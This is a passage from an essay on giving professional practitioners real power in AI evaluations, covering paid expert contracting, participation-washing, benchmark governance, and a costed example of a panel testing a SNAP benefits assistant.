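Laboratories also hire experts through other companies. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor, one of the largest, supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with tens of thousands of experts, who work part-time on contract. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and social workers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* put the median advertised rate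 for law, medicine and finance at $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another.

High pay doesn't necessarily give practitioners influence. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes a woman called Katya who joined a project where hundreds of people were writing prompts, ideal answers and checklists of criteria. Nobody told her whose AI it was. Someone in her position can't ask how people will use the product, or find out whether her criteria changed it.

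The work can also be insecure, and people who could lose it at any moment have a reason not to press an unwelcome finding. According to VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, contractors on a Mercor video project expected it to run until December and complained of sudden cuts. Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that workers have also sued Mercor over its collection and exposure of their personal data.

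Whoever pays for a test also decides which jobs it covers. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts an occupation as covered if at least five benchmark prompts match one of its tasks. By that standard, benchmarks cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations, but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations and 9 of 62 education occupations. The map includes only 29 benchmarks, all public tests of AI agents, so it understates how much medical and educational testing exists.

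Laboratories also invite professionals to red-team models before release or to sit on advisory boards. Members may see a product early, but the laboratory usually chooses them, sets the agenda and decides what to do with their advice.

Civic groups and unions can have more leverage because they have their own members or funders and can speak publicly. But a partnership can compromise that independence. Code for America, for example, helped build Public Benefits Bench while developing tools with Anthropic. A union could bargain over terms that a single contractor has to accept. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* covers such terms, including low pay, unpaid training and unclear evaluation metrics, but it is about working conditions, not test design.

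Independent evaluators such as Vals AI choose their own tests and publish without a laboratory's approval. But they can lose access to the products they test, as Vals AI did when vendors of legal products withdrew from its reports.

### Arnstein's ladder and participation-washing

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US urban programmes, published a "ladder of citizen participation" with eight rungs. The lowest two are manipulation and therapy, where officials use meetings to win people over or change their attitudes. The next three, which Arnstein called tokenism, are informing, consultation and placation. On these rungs people hear about plans, give their opinions or get a few committee seats, but officials still make the decisions. People share or hold real power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

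Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) apply a similar criticism to AI in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They warn of "participation-washing", in which a project looks inclusive because it involves people, but gives them little benefit or control. They distinguish three forms of participation. In participation as work, people supply the labour or data a system needs, often without knowing it. In participation as consultation, designers ask for views in short, occasional projects. Participation as justice is a long-term partnership that benefits both sides. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) adds that communities in such a partnership help decide whether to build a model at all.

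Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent and offer compensation, and well-paid expert work meets that demand. Such work can still be token consultation, because a lawyer paid $400 an hour may have no more influence over the product than an unpaid volunteer.

A laboratory might reply that it needs practitioners' knowledge but can get it without giving them power. *Power to the People?* (2022) offers some historical support for this, describing how large US companies used participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s. Involving users improved the products but was very unlikely to empower the participants.

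Practitioners without power can report only the failures they are asked to look for. A caseworker who is paid to check answers about income limits has no way to object that the assistant shouldn't answer immigration questions. And if a fix would be expensive, a company can ignore a finding nobody else knows about. Practitioners need some influence for their findings to cover the right problems and lead to repairs.

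From outside, it is hard to tell which rung a project is on, because a company can call almost anything a partnership. It is easier to check who sets the scope, who can publish, who must answer a finding and who can delay a release:

| Arrangement | Sets the scope | Can publish results | Must answer a finding | Can delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | OpenAI, with experts proposing tasks | OpenAI | No stated duty | OpenAI |
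| Rubric writing through a supplier | Usually the laboratory | Usually the laboratory | Usually nobody | The laboratory |
| Laboratory red-team network or advisory board | Usually the laboratory | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | The laboratory |
| Public Benefits Bench | Vals AI and its nonprofit partners | Vals AI | No stated duty | Each model's developer |

By these measures, most paid expert work ranks no higher than consultation on Arnstein's ladder, however good the resulting test. Outsiders often can't see what the experts concluded. *JudgmentBench* notes that legal benchmarks collecting experts' judgements have mostly been closed.

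### Which institution should run a benchmark

Guha and colleagues consider who could run public benchmarks for legal AI. The need is growing, since more than 1,700 legal cases have involved hallucinated facts, cases or laws, according to their co-author Daniel Ho in Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026).

Guha and colleagues divide benchmarking into six decisions: which task to test, which examples to use, how to run the systems, what to measure, which products to include and how much to disclose. Any of these can bias the result. For example, Google once announced that Gemini had beaten GPT-4 on a well-known multiple-choice test after prompting Gemini in a non-standard way, but GPT-4 did better under standard conditions.

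No existing type of institution is well placed to make all six decisions:

| Organiser | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that sell legal AI | Money and technical skill | They gain from choosing tasks and measures that favor their products |
| Law firms that buy it | They know how lawyers use the tools | They compete with each other, so they have reason to keep results private |
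| Academics | Rigorous methods and no product to sell | They lack money and access, and get little credit for repeating a test |
| Public bodies | A duty to the public | They lack technical expertise |

Guha and colleagues' recommendation depends on the budget. With a high budget, one independent organisation would do everything itself and repeat the test regularly. They base this on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that has tested face recognition systems since 1994. NIST uses private data, which makes its tests harder for vendors to game.

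A medium budget, about a tenth as large, would pay for an organisation to coordinate a consortium. Public bodies would choose the tasks, academics would design the procedures, law firms would provide money and legal expertise, and developers would give technical support. Lawyers who helped might earn credit towards their compulsory training. But law firms might steer the consortium towards their own kind of work, or insist on seeing the results before anyone else.

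With a low budget, again about a tenth of the previous one, a funder would give grants for narrow tests. Guha and colleagues would start with tools for people who can't afford a lawyer, such as chatbots that give advice on bankruptcy, housing or child custody. These people have almost no way to test the tools they use, while law firms can do at least some testing of the products they buy.

This is a sensible way to fit a project's scope to its budget, and it also suits public benefits, where answers depend on local rules too. But it treats the law firm as the source of practical knowledge. A junior lawyer who regularly corrects an AI tool's drafts may know its faults better than the partners who bought it, and she would need her own place in the consortium. An independent benchmark also can't make a vendor fix anything. It works by helping buyers choose a better product, if one exists.

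### Why findings often change nothing

Even a company that wants to act on a finding may not know what to change. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products with large language models, including engineers, designers and researchers. Seventeen of them had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements.

Sometimes the feedback was too general to act on. One team showed its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronizing. The team accepted her criticism but couldn't tell whether to change the tone, the persona, the length of the replies or the flow of the conversation.

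In other cases the result was specific, but its cause was unclear. A wrong answer may come from the model, the instructions it receives, the search tool that finds documents for it, or a combination of these. One interviewee described having "tons of parameters" to adjust and no way of knowing which mattered.

Some companies had also never agreed what they would do about a bad result. One interviewee asked colleagues what they would do if the source documents supported only half of the product's answers, and whether they would withdraw it, but nobody answered. Another interviewee said that when problems came up late, the usual response was to release the product and deal with them afterwards, but then nobody would invest in fixing them.

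Fifteen of the 19 already worked with experts in the relevant field, so more contact with practitioners would not be enough. van der Maden and colleagues suggest planning evaluation from the start, so that the team knows each component's most likely failure, how to detect it and what it could adjust. They also recommend asking experts to explain why an answer fails and changing one thing at a time. These suggestions are based on what teams said about their own work, not on a comparison of results. They should help a team find the cause of a failure, but they can't make a company act on it, which requires the company to commit itself before it sees the results.

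### A process that gives practitioners defined powers

The following steps are a proposal for avoiding these problems. Earlier evidence supports several of them, but the process as a whole is untested.

1. Recruit practitioners from different kinds of workplace, including small, rural and poorly funded ones, along with people whom the system will affect. Volunteers alone would over-represent well-resourced workplaces, so the laboratory may have to pay employers for staff cover.

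2. Pay for all the time people spend, including training and meetings. Contracts should run for a fixed term, so that the laboratory can't drop someone for reporting an awkward failure.

3. Let practitioners explore before showing them any criteria. They should first write down what they would expect from a good reply, then try the system on whatever problems they choose. Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, also recommend starting with red-teaming and building benchmarks once it is clear what to measure. They lead two organisations called Humane Intelligence that carry out such evaluations, so they have an interest in the advice, but it fits the evidence on how people write criteria.

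4. Draft the cases and criteria together with engineers. The practitioner explains what is wrong with a reply and what harm it could do, while the engineer records the model version, the instructions and any documents the system retrieved. It helps to have a broker who understands both sides. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) studies how people in this role manage differences in power between developers and participants.

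5. Keep some cases in a held-out set that the laboratory can't train on. An outside organisation should look after it. If the model runs on the laboratory's own servers, every test sends the questions there, so the contract must forbid storing them for training. The outside organisation should also replace some cases after each round.

6. Answer every finding in writing by an agreed date. A named manager should state what the company will change or why it won't change anything.

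7. Retest the original case, several variants of it and the held-out set. Variants help to show whether the company fixed the underlying problem or only one answer.

8. Let practitioners publish their findings and the company's replies after a fixed delay, without needing approval.

A power to delay a release is harder to design. A veto would give a few unelected practitioners control over a product that might help many other people. But if their panel can only advise, the company can ignore it. One compromise would be to let the panel hold a release for two weeks if a severe failure remains unresolved. After that, an executive could release the product only by signing a public explanation.

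### An illustration: a benefits assistant

Suppose a company is preparing an assistant that answers questions about SNAP in three states. It recruits 12 caseworkers and eligibility workers from county offices, call centres and nonprofits, and four people who have applied for benefits. The hours and rates below are assumptions:

| Work | People | Total hours | Hourly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
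| Free exploration | 12 caseworkers and 4 applicants | 128 | $80 | $10,240 |
| Drafting cases and criteria | 12 caseworkers | 192 | $80 | $15,360 |
| Technical help and diagnosis | 2 engineers | 80 | $150 | $12,000 |
| Checking answers against the rules | 2 policy experts | 60 | $120 | $7,200 |
| Marking replies, in two rounds | 12 caseworkers | 120 | $80 | $9,600 |
| Reviewing the company's answers | 12 caseworkers and 4 applicants | 80 | $80 | $6,400 |
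| Coordination | 1 broker | 160 | $80 | $12,800 |
| Total | 21 people | 820 | | $73,600 |

If each case takes two hours to draft and check, the panel produces 96 cases, or 32 per state. Half go into the held-out set. Two caseworkers each spend 15 minutes marking every reply, so a full round takes 48 hours. The two rounds take 96 hours, which leaves 24 hours for discussing disagreements.

During the free exploration, a caseworker notices that the assistant tells a client who missed her interview to submit a new application. The client can normally ask for another interview within 30 days of applying, and she could lose some benefits by starting again, because SNAP counts them from the original application date. The engineer's log shows that the search tool retrieved a page about rejected applications. The company adjusts only the search tool, then reruns the case with ten variants. If the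 advice is now right in all of them, the search tool was probably the cause.

An applicant complains that the product's replies are too long to read on a phone. The company refuses to shorten them because, in its own tests, shorter replies left out exceptions that affect some clients. Both concerns may be valid. The company's written response to the complaint records the disagreement, and anyone who later buys or regulates the product can read it.

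Like other small expert tests, the held-out set can't give a precise failure rate. If the assistant failed 12 of its 48 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 39%, even if the cases were a random sample of clients' questions.

### Cost, speed, confidentiality and capture

The total in the illustration depends heavily on pay. If the caseworkers and applicants earned $300 an hour, the top median rate on the job board, the total would rise to $188,000. At $24 an hour it would be about $44,000, but experienced people would be hard to recruit at that rate.

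A large laboratory could afford any of these sums. GDPval needed nine comparisons per task for each model, and each comparison took over an hour. If graders did every comparison separately, grading one model on 220 tasks took about 2,000 hours, more than twice as long as the whole benefits exercise.

Cost is a more serious objection for a small company or a wider test. Covering all 50 states with 32 cases each would take 3,200 hours of drafting, or $256,000 at the same rate. The company would have to start with the states or topics where mistakes do the most harm.

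However, a test built without practitioners to save money and time can turn out to be of little use. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) criticises an earlier test of legal search whose builders explained that involving legal experts would have taken significant money and time. The test required systems to find the facts of a case using only a later judgment that cited it. According to *Legal RAG Bench*, this is usually impossible and has little practical value even when it can be done. A lawyer might have identified the problem before the test was built.

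Developers who release models often would not have to wait long for a standing panel, because most of its work happens only once. Re-marking the 48 held-out cases for a new model would take 24 hours in total, or two hours per caseworker, which the panel could do in a couple of days. An automated grader could check minor updates between panel reviews.

Caseworkers can't hand over client files, and lawyers have a duty to protect their clients' secrets. Paid expert work already puts confidential information at risk. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* reports that some of Mercor's contractors keep their regular jobs, and that the company's chief executive acknowledged trade secrets could be compromised. Practitioners can reduce the risk by inventing cases based on typical problems and having a colleague check that nobody could recognise a real client.

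Companies have a fair reason to keep an unreleased product secret for a while, and publishing a dangerous failure before it is fixed could help people exploit it. Delaying publication by, say, 90 days would address most of these concerns. The right to publish should cover findings, replies and retired test cases, but not the current held-out set.

The hardest problem is capture, where the people a test is meant to check gain control over it. Practitioners who hope for more paid work may go easy on the company without being asked to. The company could pay an outside organisation to choose and pay the panel, but that organisation might also want its contract renewed. Fixed terms for the panel, regular changes of membership and some public or charitable money would help. Practitioners can also have their own interests, such as protecting their jobs. Publishing the reasons for each finding would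 let others in the field challenge it.

### Measuring influence

The simplest measure of influence is the share of confirmed findings that led to a change in the product and passed a retest. Companies should report it by severity. Suppose a panel reports 32 minor failures and eight severe ones, and the company fixes 28 of the minor ones and two of the severe ones. It could truthfully report fixing 75% of the failures, even though it fixed only 25% of the severe ones.

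Other useful figures are the median number of days before the company replied, the share of cases outside the scope it first proposed, and the number of findings that practitioners published over the company's objections. The number of delayed releases is harder to interpret, because zero could mean either that the product had no severe failures or that the panel was afraid to delay a release.

Some of the failures the panel finds would have come to light anyway. To estimate how many, the company could give the outside organisation a sealed list of known failures before the panel starts work. Reviewers, ideally from neither side, could then compare the panel's findings with the list. Their independence matters because an entry as vague as "sometimes gives outdated rules" could cover almost anything. Findings that don't match an entry are failures the company's own testing had missed.

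Sloane and colleagues propose a searchable database of design failures, including projects where participation itself failed. Laboratories could add the findings they rejected and explain why. If a failure described in one of those findings later harmed someone, the record would show that the laboratory had known about it and who had decided not to act.
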